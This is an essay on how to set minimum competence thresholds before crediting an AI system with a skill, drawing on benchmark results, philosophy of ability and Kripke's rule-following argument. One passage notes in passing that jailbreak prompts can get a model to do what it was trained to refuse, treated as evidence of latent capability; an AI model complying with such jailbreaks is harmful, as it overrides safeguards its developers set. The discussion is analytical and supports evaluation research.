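# Minimum competence thresholds for attributing a skill to an AI system

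## What it means to set a minimum for a skill

A minimum competence threshold is the lowest standard that an artificial intelligence (AI) system must meet to count as having a skill. The skill may be as narrow as adding two whole numbers or as broad as writing software. Anyone who says that a system "can translate" applies such a threshold, usually without stating it. Test makers express the threshold as a pass mark, which is a score on a particular test. Schools and professional boards have long set pass marks for people, and much of their method also works for machines. However, the assumption that a candidate who correctly answers an unfamiliar question has probably worked the answer out is less reliable for a system trained on a large part of the public internet, because the question may have been in its training data.

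Suppose a system answers 57 when asked "What is 23 + 34?" It may have worked out the sum, retrieved the line "23 + 34 = 57" that it had stored from a web page, picked a number between 50 and 60 at random, or followed an earlier instruction to answer 57 to every question. The output is the same in all four cases, but most people would say that only a system that works out the sum can add.

A threshold that sorts these systems must specify what counts as success on a query (one instance of the task, such as the pair 23 and 34), how often and over what range of queries the system must succeed, and by what means it must do so. Requiring frequent success excludes the guesser, and changing the numbers exposes the system told to answer 57. The system with the stored sum is harder to exclude because it matches a real adder on every pair in its store. To exclude it, a tester needs either queries from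 outside the store or some evidence about how the system produces its answers.

### Success on a single query

Even in addition, where an answer either equals the sum or does not, a tester has to decide how to score "about 57", a correct sum with a wrong explanation, and a refusal to answer. Open-ended tasks require many more such decisions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) contrasts an awkward phrase, an unresolved request and materially incorrect advice, which should not automatically be treated the same way. On this view, failure can still have a yes-or-no definition if it specifies which outcomes count as failures.

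That choice can matter a great deal when a model declines to answer. The same work describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who sorted the responses of three families of language models into correct, avoidant and incorrect. Models with extra training in following instructions answered correctly more often and avoided fewer questions, but they also gave plausible wrong answers more often, some of which human participants overlooked. A tester who treats "I don't know" as no better than a wrong answer will favour these models, while one who penalises wrong answers more heavily may rank them lower.

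Current success rules differ just as widely. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) mentions a test of professional work that gives partial credit and a legal test whose main measure gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. A memo with one invented citation among twenty could earn most of the marks under partial credit but none under the legal rule.

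### How often, and over what range

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' scores depend on how often they are required to succeed. The Google team gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When one success among repeated tries was enough, they scored 100%. When every try at every variant had to be right, they averaged 85.8%. The team had kept only starting questions on which at least one of five models had already made an error, so the figures exaggerate how often models make errors on everyday tasks. Even so, how reliable the same models appear on the same material depends on which rule is used.

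Small error rates also accumulate. A system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets twenty sums in a row right only a little more than half the time. An accuracy of 97% may be enough for someone checking a single bill, but a company that runs a payroll overnight would need a much higher one.

Another problem is the range of tasks a skill covers. Someone who says that a child can add means that the child can do sums beyond those on yesterday's worksheet. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim of competence concerns the whole family of problems that one rule governs, including larger instances and equivalent wordings. In their test, a model reads comparisons between neighbours in a line of people, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and must determine whether the person at one end stands in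 front of the person at the other. The same rule applies to four names and to two thousand. Each problem has two versions with the same answer. The second restates some comparisons in reverse ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffles the text.

For lines of 4 to 1,024 people, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, got 99.9% of problems right with the original wording and 99.4% with the equivalent wording. For lines of 2,048 people, it scored 94% with the original wording and 65% with the equivalent one, where random guessing would score about 50%. Testing only up to 1,024 people would have missed this drop, though length alone may not explain it, because the longest problems were also presented differently from the rest.

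Jiang and Zhai conclude that a finite test can expose a failure somewhere in the family but cannot certify the family as a whole. The philosopher Saul Kripke went much further, arguing that no finite run of past answers settles which rule a person was following. In practice, testers state a range and limit their claim to it. Evidence can support the claim that a system "adds pairs of numbers of up to ten digits", but the claim that it "adds", with no limit, goes beyond what any list of sums can show.

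### Competence and performance

When GPT-5.4 gets the longest problems wrong, it might lack the ordering rule, or it might have the rule but make mistakes applying it over thousands of lines of text. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms for this difference in 1965. Competence is the underlying skill, and performance is what a speaker or system does on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to AI and illustrated it with studies of infants. Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern for gravity, which might suggest they don't know that unsupported objects fall. But when psychologists showed infants a puppet show in which some objects floated in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones. They had some knowledge of falling, which poor control of their hands may have hidden.

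*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes three hindrances particular to language models, taken from the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf: demands that the task makes besides the skill in question, limits on computation, and interference from other processes inside the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first. A model not trained to follow instructions may be unable to reply in the format a test requires, yet still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) accordingly adopts the rule that a failed performance does not by itself imply a missing competence.

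A test's background conditions are everything other than the query, such as the wording of the prompt, the settings that control how the model picks its words, the tools it may use, and the examples it sees first. These conditions can affect scores greatly. *Measured or Real?* (2026) put the same 2,365 easy multiple-choice questions to several small models under 32 combinations of wording, order of options and number of worked examples. One model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged 61% correct, but its score varied by 26 percentage points across the combinations, mostly with the number of examples. An older model of the same size had almost the same average and varied by only 8 points. If the pass mark fell within Qwen2.5-0.5B's 26-point range, whether the model passed would depend on the tester's choice of format.

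The distinction lets a determined defender blame every failure on the test conditions. Firestone proposes removing the suspected hindrance and testing again. For example, chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but that might be only because of the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee, Nim, American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because his vocal tract could not explain this failure, it was much stronger evidence of a missing ability. Similarly, if a model still adds incorrectly when given clear wording, worked examples and room to write out its steps, that is stronger evidence of a missing skill than an error on a single oddly phrased question.

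### By what means

Success can mislead as badly as failure because of how developers build language models. A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. During training, the program receives text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that really came next more probable. Training uses up to trillions of tokens, according to van Duijn and colleagues. Developers then train the model further on sample instructions and replies, and on people's preferences between replies. To answer a question, the finished model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

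Training a model to predict text does not require it to learn to add. Storing "23 + 34 = 57" and learning a general method of addition both make "57" more probable after "23 + 34 =", so either improves the model's predictions. Reproduction means producing answers by retrieving stored examples or fragments of them, while rule-following means using a procedure that also covers cases absent from the training data, though some philosophers require more than that for rule-following.

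Counting the possible problems shows when a model could plausibly be reproducing sums from its training text. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and trillions of tokens could contain all of their sums many times over. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of twenty-digit numbers, and no body of text could contain more than a tiny fraction of their sums. Correct answers are therefore strong evidence against the storage of whole sums only when the numbers are long and random.

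Few skills allow such a count. For a legal question or a programming task, an investigator would need to search the training text for the question and close variants of it. Van Duijn and colleagues note that companies with commercial models seldom publish every element of their models and training, so an outsider usually cannot check whether a correct answer was in the training text. Test makers respond by keeping questions secret. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) has a private set of questions alongside the public ones, to detect models that have been fitted to the public set. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% over successive versions to prevent memorisation, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Secrecy keeps the exact question out of the training text but not similar questions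 with similar answers, and it does not help with small sums, which are already in print everywhere.

Even if a question was not in a model's training data, the model may answer it by a shortcut, a procedure other than the intended one that gives right answers on the cases tested. Jiang and Zhai point out a shortcut in their own test. Their questions are always about the two people at the ends of a line. If Amy is at one end and the text says she is in front of Bob, she must be in front of everyone else, so that one sentence is enough to answer the question. A perfect score on a line of a thousand people therefore does not show that the model can link a long chain of comparisons.

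Most uses of a system include cases that nobody tested, and its performance on those cases depends on how it produced its answers in the tested ones. The method does not matter to someone who needs only the answers within a fixed and fully tested range. For example, a complete and correct table of two-digit sums serves a user who will never add anything larger. The conditional analysis of model abilities takes the method into account by defining an ability in terms of whether a system succeeds when its output is best explained as aimed at the task.

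### Why anyone needs a yes or no

Performance comes in degrees, and a tester could publish just the score and the conditions, but a yes-or-no decision requires a minimum. A licensing body must decide whether to admit a candidate, and an employer must decide whether to delegate a piece of work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models averaged 65%. That figure alone does not settle whether to delegate anything. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarized the verdict on the six models and eleven tasks as "not yet". A November round had a similar result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found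 that none of six models met the group's employee standard, including the two at the top of its general capability index.

Claims of progress contain thresholds too, often in a single word. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick takes artificial general intelligence to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and judges Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" there. Both uses of "most" set a minimum. Two readers could agree on every observation about the model and still disagree about the claim if one requires three quarters of the tasks and the other just over half.

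Safety decisions work the same way, with more at stake. Anthropic tests how much its models help with dangerous biology and decides whether each has crossed a threshold. For Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing participants' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, though no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the next threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have reversed it.

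Any threshold can produce false passes, which credit a system with a skill it lacks, and false fails, which deny it a skill it has. A stricter pass mark on the same test reduces false passes but increases false fails, and which is worse depends on the use. If a hospital wants software to add up drug doses, a false pass is worse because it may injure a patient, while a false fail leaves a pharmacist doing sums that the software could have done. In a screen for dangerous skills, a false fail is worse because it may lead a developer to release a system that can help someone make a weapon. That person can also try again after a bad answer, so a system that succeeds on one attempt in four may be well above the threshold for a biosecurity screen, even though it would be useless for adding doses.

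## How philosophers define having an ability

Philosophers usually use the word "ability" to cover both skills, such as adding, and simpler powers, such as raising an arm. They have long debated what it takes to have an ability, mainly because of the problem of free will, which raises the question of whether a person could have acted differently if earlier events determined everything she did. David Hume, in the eighteenth century, and G. E. Moore, in the early twentieth, thought she could, in the sense that she would have acted differently if she had chosen to. This idea became the simple conditional analysis of ability, according to which an agent can do something if and only if it would do it if it tried.

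The analysis gets most ordinary cases right and explains how a sleeping accountant can still add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reproduces its best-known counterexample, which comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A man will not touch a bowl of small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would, because he would choose to only if his aversion had gone. But he cannot bring himself to choose to, so he is unable to take a sweet even though the "if" statement about him is true.

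Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, imagine a patient whose coma prevents her from having any thoughts but leaves intact the mechanisms that would take her from one thought to the next. If she tried to add 279 and 315 in her head, she would get the right answer. But in an important sense she cannot add them, because she cannot start. A language model trained to refuse every sum may be in much the same position.

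The analysis also implies that people lack abilities they have. When a good golfer misses an easy putt, she has tried and failed, so it is false that she would sink it if she tried. A defender can answer that she lacked the specific ability to sink that putt at that moment but kept the general ability to sink putts like it. Similarly, a trained tennis player who is miles from any court has the general ability to serve but not the specific one. Claims about what an AI system can do are usually about general abilities, so a single failure, such as a wrong sum, does not refute them.

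### Dispositions and success rates

Philosophers known as the new dispositionalists, including Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin, tried to repair the analysis by comparing abilities to properties like fragility. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone struck it. Fara says an agent has the ability to do something in certain circumstances if and only if it has the disposition to do it when, in those circumstances, it tries. The golfer keeps her disposition even when a gust of wind carries the ball away.

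The coma patient is a harder case. Fara argues that nothing has a disposition to respond to conditions it cannot be in, so a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Critics find this implausible, because a nail does not change how bouncy rubber is. Vetter and Jaster conclude that an intact mechanism is enough for a disposition, but that an ability also requires that the agent can start the mechanism.

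Some philosophers argue that some abilities need much less regular success than dispositions do. Usain Bolt was able to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, the world record, though he failed almost every time he tried. People also use many abilities without trying. In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter gives the example of a cyclist who makes small movements to keep her balance on a wet road.

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, replaces the single "if" statement with a proportion. On this "success view", an agent can do something if and only if it succeeds in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to do it. One missed putt hardly lowers the golfer's proportion. The coma patient is in a coma in all the relevant situations and never intends to add anything, so her proportion is undefined and she lacks the ability. Jaster extends the view to abilities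 that involve no intention, such as smelling and digesting.

The context in which someone makes the claim determines which situations are relevant. A nurse at the bedside has in mind only situations in which the patient is in a coma, while a colleague who says "she can add" is thinking of the patient's working life. Context also determines what proportion is sufficient. The success view therefore includes a minimum competence threshold, but whoever makes the claim sets the number.

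### An account for machine learning models

It is unclear whether a language model intends anything. Philosophers designed the conditional analysis of model abilities for machine learning models, and it avoids this question. It starts from three requirements. The first is reliability. More reliable success at a task is stronger evidence that the model can do it, other things being equal. Second, the analysis must separate competence from performance, so that a poor prompt can lower a model's score without removing its skill. The third requirement is non-coincidence, which means that accidental successes must not count as evidence of the skill and testers need a way to spot them.

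On the conditional analysis, a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across queries, it succeeds if it tries to do the task. A model "tries" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which implies nothing about a will. A simpler definition, requiring only reliable success in some set of background conditions, would also allow for poor prompts and rule out lucky guesses, but a model that had stored every answer on the test would satisfy it.

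Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the kind of reasoning which concludes that a language model never tries to add because it only predicts tokens. They consider it a fallacy because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. On the conditional analysis, the better explanation is the one that better predicts how the output would change if the input were different.

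A tester can check this by seeing whether the output changes when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and stays the same when it changes in ways that don't. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", the tester can replace 23 with 24 and check that the answer changes, then ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" and check that it stays at 57. Changing the number exposes a model that was told to answer 57 to everything, and changing only the wording will usually expose one that picks numbers at random. A model that wrongly answers 56 may still be trying to add if its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording.

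The tester has to choose changes that distinguish the skill from other procedures. A model that mistakenly multiplied 23 and 34 instead of adding them would answer 782, and its answer would also change with the numbers and stay the same when the question was reworded. Testing it on 24 + 33 would distinguish adding from multiplying, because the sum is still 57 but the product rises to 792. Many altered-input experiments use the same idea to tell adding from recalling stored sums. For some skills, few changes leave the correct answer the same. Almost any change to a sentence affects its correct translation, so a tester of translation may have to examine the model's internal workings as well.

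The full protocol has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as a query and as a success, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Put every query to the model and record the output.
4. Decide which outputs are tries, using a test chosen in advance, and discard the rest.
5. Credit the model with the skill if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries it tried. If there is no such set, conclude that it lacks the skill.

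A tester can conclude that a system has an ability after finding one good set of conditions, but concluding that it lacks the ability is less secure, because the tester has tried only a few of the possible prompts and a better one may exist.

Suppose a tester gives two models the same 1,000 sums. Model A tries on 700 of them and gets 665 right. Model B tries on 20 and gets 19 right. Both succeed on 95% of their tries, but on the conditional analysis A's result is much stronger evidence of a skill, because the evidence improves as a model tries on more queries. Chance affects a success rate more when there are fewer tries. If the tries were a random sample, A's results would fit a true success rate of roughly 93% to 96%, while B's would fit one of about 76% to 99%. B's tries may also cover only a narrow range of sums. If all 20 involved round numbers, B's 19 successes would be weak evidence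 of how it would do on the other 980 queries.

Model B may still add as well as model A, but it is certainly less useful, because it produces 19 correct sums from genuine tries while A produces 665. A report for users should therefore include how often a model tries as well as how often its tries succeed.

### Problems for the definition

The definition does not say how often a model must succeed to count as succeeding "reliably", and no single figure would suit every use. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish the strength of a disposition, which is how likely it is to show under given conditions, from its robustness, which is the range of conditions under which it shows. A dog that nearly always sits for its owner but ignores everyone else has a strong but not very robust disposition to sit. We might still call it well trained, because only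 the owner has to manage it. We might also call a dog aggressive as a precaution, even if it rarely attacks. The conditional analysis requires strength, since the model must succeed reliably across queries, but very little robustness, since one set of background conditions is enough.

A model that refuses to do any addition raises the same problem as the coma patient. Because it never tries, no output can show that the "if" statement is false, so the definition may count the model as able to add. Jaster's success view avoids this by requiring at least one relevant situation in which the agent intends to act. The conditional analysis can similarly require that some action by which the model would succeed be practically available to it. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model assigns high probability to outputs that carry it out.

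Refusals are seldom complete, because prompts known as jailbreaks can get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. If a jailbreak reliably produces correct sums, the model can add. A little further training often removes the refusals too. Strictly, that training produces a different model, but if very little is needed, that is indirect evidence that the original had the skill. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. A perfect filter that blocked every correct sum would leave the model's skill intact, although the model and filter together could not add.

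Judging a model by its best background conditions may also credit it with work done by the person who wrote the prompt. The best conditions are still worth using because the same prompt can hinder one model more than another, so a fair comparison may require different prompts. If a prompt contains the answer and the model merely copies it, the behavioural test detects this, because the output changes when the tester alters the answer. A prompt that sets out column addition and fills in every carried digit is harder to judge, because the model still responds to the numbers but the prompter has done part of the sum.

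One way to handle this is to measure how much help changes a model's success rate. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) defines three success rates for a task that depends on earlier steps: one with no help, one with the earlier steps correctly supplied, and one with false versions of them supplied. In a hypothetical addition test, a model might get 40% of long sums right unaided and 95% with the correct carried digits supplied. This would suggest that it can add columns but often loses track of what to carry. If its score fell below 40% with wrong carried digits, the tester would know that the model relied on the prompt even when the prompt was wrong.

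Another way is to average over prompts. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, a model has a capability only if its average performance, over a range of queries and prompts, is significantly above a baseline and remains so after small changes in wording. If a model gets 99% of sums right with one prompt and 30% with each of nine others, its best score is 99% but its average is about 37%. The average is a better guide to how the model will perform when ordinary users phrase their own questions. The best score is more relevant when screening for dangerous skills, because a determined user can search for the prompt that works.

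Under the conditional analysis, a language model also seems to count as able to add when a calculator does the sum. This is because the model is defined as its parameters and architecture, and everything else, including the calculator, is a background condition. However, testers can also treat anything that stays fixed across all the tests as part of the model, in which case the claim is about the model with its calculator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* adopts this approach and lists both the identity of the system and its tools and settings among the elements of an evaluation.

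The hardest case is a shortcut that works every time. Suppose every price in a shop ends in .99, and a program totals two prices by adding the whole pounds, adding one more and writing .98 at the end. For £2.99 and £3.99 it correctly gives £6.98. As long as the shop keeps its pricing, the program is never wrong, and on the conditional analysis it has a specific ability to add prices in that shop. It lacks the general ability, because it would give the wrong total if an item were priced at £2.50. The program is therefore right in every case that exists but not in every possible case, which is a stronger condition.

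The conditional analysis accepts a shortcut as a way of having a skill if it works in every possible case. On this view, even a complete table of two-digit sums can add two-digit numbers. Many people find this hard to accept for broader skills. Millière and Buckner recall Ned Block's imaginary machine, often called Blockhead, which holds intelligent conversations by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges. They note that real language models are not literally like this, since their memory is limited and they produce text that was not in their training data. But anyone who thinks Blockhead lacks intelligence must require more than success in every case, and include something about the process in the definition of the skill. The conditional analysis permits this, because a tester can define success partly by what happens inside the model. However, Kripke's argument about rules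 casts doubt on whether any finite record can establish which process a system follows.

### Skills defined by their links to other skills

All of these definitions consider one skill at a time. An older tradition in psychological testing treats a skill as a theoretical construct that nobody can observe directly and that gets its meaning from its links to other constructs and to test results. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed this view in 1955 and called the set of links a nomological network. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should adopt this view for language models.

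Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the skill it is meant to measure, and Freiesleben compares three accounts of it. Denny Borsboom's causal account requires that the skill exist and that differences in the skill cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this hard to defend for language models, because researchers have traced internal mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours such as addition. The causal account is therefore more promising for addition than for reasoning. The inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane asks whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score. Freiesleben objects that this account gives little help in working out what the skill is.

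The network approach starts with a theory of the skill. For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests borrowing the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported model of human abilities in which reasoning consists of narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and is linked to other abilities, such as working memory. Researchers then build a test for each task, check that it covers the task properly, and compare it with independent tests of the same thing. They combine the results into a reasoning score, which they compute for many models. These scores should correlate with scores for working memory but not with scores for something theoretically distinct, such as emotional intelligence. If they don't fit this pattern, either the tests or the theory must change, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

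For addition, a network might include the prediction that models that add well also subtract well. If many models scored highly on familiar sums but badly on subtraction, we would have reason to suspect that the addition test was measuring stored answers.

As a minimum standard, this approach requires a test's scores to fit the predicted pattern of correlations, but it sets no pass mark for a single system. If thirty models' scores for addition and subtraction rise together from 2% to 99%, the pattern supports the claim that the tests measure what they should, but someone still has to set separately the lowest score at which a model counts as able to add.

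Correlations may also be too easy to find. If larger models are better at nearly everything, most pairs of scores will rise together whatever the tests measure, so the predictions of no correlation are the more demanding check. Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that if a real causal structure exists, correlations will be among its effects, so a good fit is at least necessary. Applying a theory of human abilities to machines is also risky, because their skills may be related to one another differently. Freiesleben accepts this risk and starts from the human theory because people who hear that a model can "reason" will take the word in its human sense.

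### Where the line falls in a graded series

Suppose a developer saves 1,000 copies of a model during training, and accuracy on ten-digit sums rises in even steps from 0% for the earliest copy to 99.9% for the latest. The earliest copy cannot add and the latest can, so it seems some copy must be the first that can add. But that copy would get only one more sum in a thousand right than the copy before it, which hardly seems enough to separate a system that can add from one that cannot. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

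One reply is that the line depends on what the skill is needed for. An office that runs 5,000 payroll sums overnight and can correct only one mistake by hand each morning needs 99.98% accuracy, which none of the 1,000 copies reaches. For a rough check of a single bill, 95% might be enough, and the last 50 copies would all do. Jaster accepts the consequence that one person can truthfully say an agent has an ability while another person, in a different context, truthfully says the same agent lacks it. The two copies on either side of a line still hardly differ, so testers should present the line as the point where a decision changes, not as the point where the skill appeared.

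Another reply is to leave the line vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the boundary between actions and other events probably has borderline cases, and that the idea of ability inherits them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) allows for borderline cases by setting two cut-offs on the probability that a model solves a problem. Below the lower one, which is close to zero, success is practically impossible. Above the higher one, the model can solve the problem reliably, and in between its results vary widely. If the higher cut-off were 95%, about 950 of the 1,000 copies would fall in between. The puzzle also arises again at the cut-offs, because one copy would be the first that could add reliably, and the definition allows the higher cut-off to be anything above 0% and up to 100%.

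The remaining reply is to give up the line and report degrees. Jaster offers a simple model in which the degree of an ability combines reliability, R, with the average quality of the agent's performances, A, where a situation with no performance counts as zero:

SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

SR is the overall success rate, and m and n are weights that depend on the context. Suppose that one translation system produces a usable text 95% of the time, with an average quality of 0.6, while another does so 80% of the time, with an average quality of 0.75. If m is 0.8 and n is 0.2, the first system scores 0.88 and the second 0.79. If the weights are swapped, the first scores 0.67 and the second 0.76. Reporting degrees avoids having to name the first copy that can add. However, a publisher choosing between these systems would still have to decide how much quality matters and what minimum score a system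 needs before it can be used.

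## Whether finite behaviour can show that a rule is followed

Anyone who says that a system can add is making a claim about sums it has not been given. The evidence is a finite list of answers, while the rule of addition covers every pair of numbers. Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed this gap in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he distinguished following a rule from merely acting in accordance with it. A toddler pushing chess pieces around a board may happen to make three legal moves in a row without following the rules of chess.

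In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a teacher trains a pupil to write out a series by adding 2 each time. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way as before. What he wrote up to 1,000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". The teacher can reword the instruction, but the pupil may take the new words in an unexpected way too. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains that Wittgenstein concluded that interpretation cannot ultimately make one continuation correct. To follow a rule is to take part in a practice in which people accept some applications and reject others.

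### Kripke's argument

Saul Kripke made the difficulty more precise in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. The figure is arbitrary, but everyone has some such limit, because nobody has done more than finitely many sums. Someone now asks Jones for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

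x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If the sceptic is right, Jones should have answered 5. *Kripkenstein*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, stresses that quus is as well defined as addition and that the two functions agree on every sum Jones has ever done.

The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 but asks what makes it true that Jones meant plus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic allows Jones perfect knowledge of her past behaviour and everything in her mind. If she still cannot find a fact that settles the matter, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one. Such a fact would have to distinguish addition from all its rivals and show why Jones is justified in answering 125.

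Her past answers cannot show which function she meant, since they fit both. She might say that she learned a general instruction, such as "put two heaps of marbles together and count the result". But perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 if either original heap had 57 or more marbles. A written algorithm doesn't help either, because the sceptic can reinterpret its symbols.

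Kripke also considered a machine built to add, which will eventually wear out or run out of digits. We call what happens then a breakdown, rather than the correct result of some other function, because we know what the machine's designer intended. It is harder to appeal to the designer's intention with a language model, because its developers intended it to predict text and reply helpfully, and nobody wrote the part that does sums.

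Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which rule Jones follows. A tester who sets that doubt aside still faces the more practical question of whether a list of right answers is good evidence of how a model will answer next. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the quus example to this question. They treat a model's training data as its finite history of use. They argue that success on new questions, even ones unlike those in training, only makes the history longer, and they support this with experiments on sums of increasing length.

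### Dispositions, simplicity and primitive facts

There are three objections to the reply that Jones meant addition because she would have said 125 if anyone had asked. This reply is a claim about her dispositions, much like the conditional analysis of ability. First, her dispositions are finite, because most numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Second, people make systematic errors. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and therefore gives 28 for 19 + 19. We want to say that he adds badly, but if dispositions determine what he means, he is correctly calculating something else. Third, a description of Jones's dispositions covers what she will answer but leaves out what she should answer under the rule.

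Simon Blackburn defended the dispositional reply against the first objection by comparing Jones to a glass. A glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Jones may likewise be disposed to give the sum of numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without becoming a different sort of thing, but Jones would need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet nobody thinks this shows that she has the potential to become world champion.

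Jared Warren tried to deal with errors by counting only what Jones does in normal situations, when she is clear-headed and nothing interferes with her thinking. Testers do something similar when they give a model clear wording and room to write out its steps before concluding that it cannot add. But a clear-headed Jones who gives the sum could still mean some quus-like function and be answering wrongly by that function's standard, an objection raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The obvious fix is to define normal situations as those in which she means addition, but that assumes what the definition was supposed to explain.

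Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, argues that the finite size of a mind is not the real source of the paradox. A rule does not have to contain infinitely many answers, as long as a person can carry out a process that extends to whatever case comes up. In column addition, for example, each column presents two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so somebody who knows what to do in those 200 cases can add numbers of any length. A sceptic will still ask why this is not a process that changes at the 57th column. But it helps a tester to know that a finite system could contain everything addition requires.

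Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus, whose definition has an extra clause. David Lewis argued that adding is a more natural way of going on, and so a more eligible thing for Jones to mean. Boghossian doubts that a notion of naturalness designed for physical properties extends to mathematical functions. Kripke and Crispin Wright objected that Jones already knows what she means, so she does not infer it from the simplest account of her past behaviour.

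Wright's and Kripke's objection has less force when the subject is an AI system, because a tester is an outsider and has to infer what the system is doing. Simplicity is a reasonable guide for that inference, but it can mislead, because a rule that is simple to write in mathematical notation may not be the one that training most easily produces. A network might learn separate procedures for short and long numbers more readily than a single procedure for both.

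Primitivists hold that meaning addition is a basic state that no other facts explain. Kripke called this desperate, because it leaves the state mysterious and doesn't explain how a finite state could exclude every quus-like reading. Colin McGinn and Boghossian replied that Kripke had not shown that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of another kind. They may be right, but a tester who accepts primitivism still has no way to find out which systems are in the basic state.

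### A shared practice, and machines outside it

In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke gives up looking for a fact about Jones alone. People may say that she means addition if her answers "agree with those of the community in enough cases, especially the simple ones", and if her mistakes are not often bizarre. An answer of 28 for 19 + 19 looks like a slip in a familiar procedure, but 5 for 68 + 57 does not. This criterion is close to a minimum competence threshold, although Kripke does not say how many cases are enough. It also gives testers a reason to examine wrong answers instead of only counting them.

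The main objection is that a community has also done only finitely many sums. If nothing about Jones settles whether she means plus or quus, it is unclear how adding more people with the same limitation would help. Boghossian raised a related problem. The solution gives a rule for when people ought to call Jones an adder, so it relies on the notion of following a rule, which the sceptic has called into question.

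In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Pettit tries to show how rule-following could arise from practices common across the human species. People become sensitive to examples of a class of things, as even simple animals can. By acting together, they become aware of the class itself. Because they teach and learn from one another, they also come to recognise that when two of them classify something differently, at least one is not working properly.

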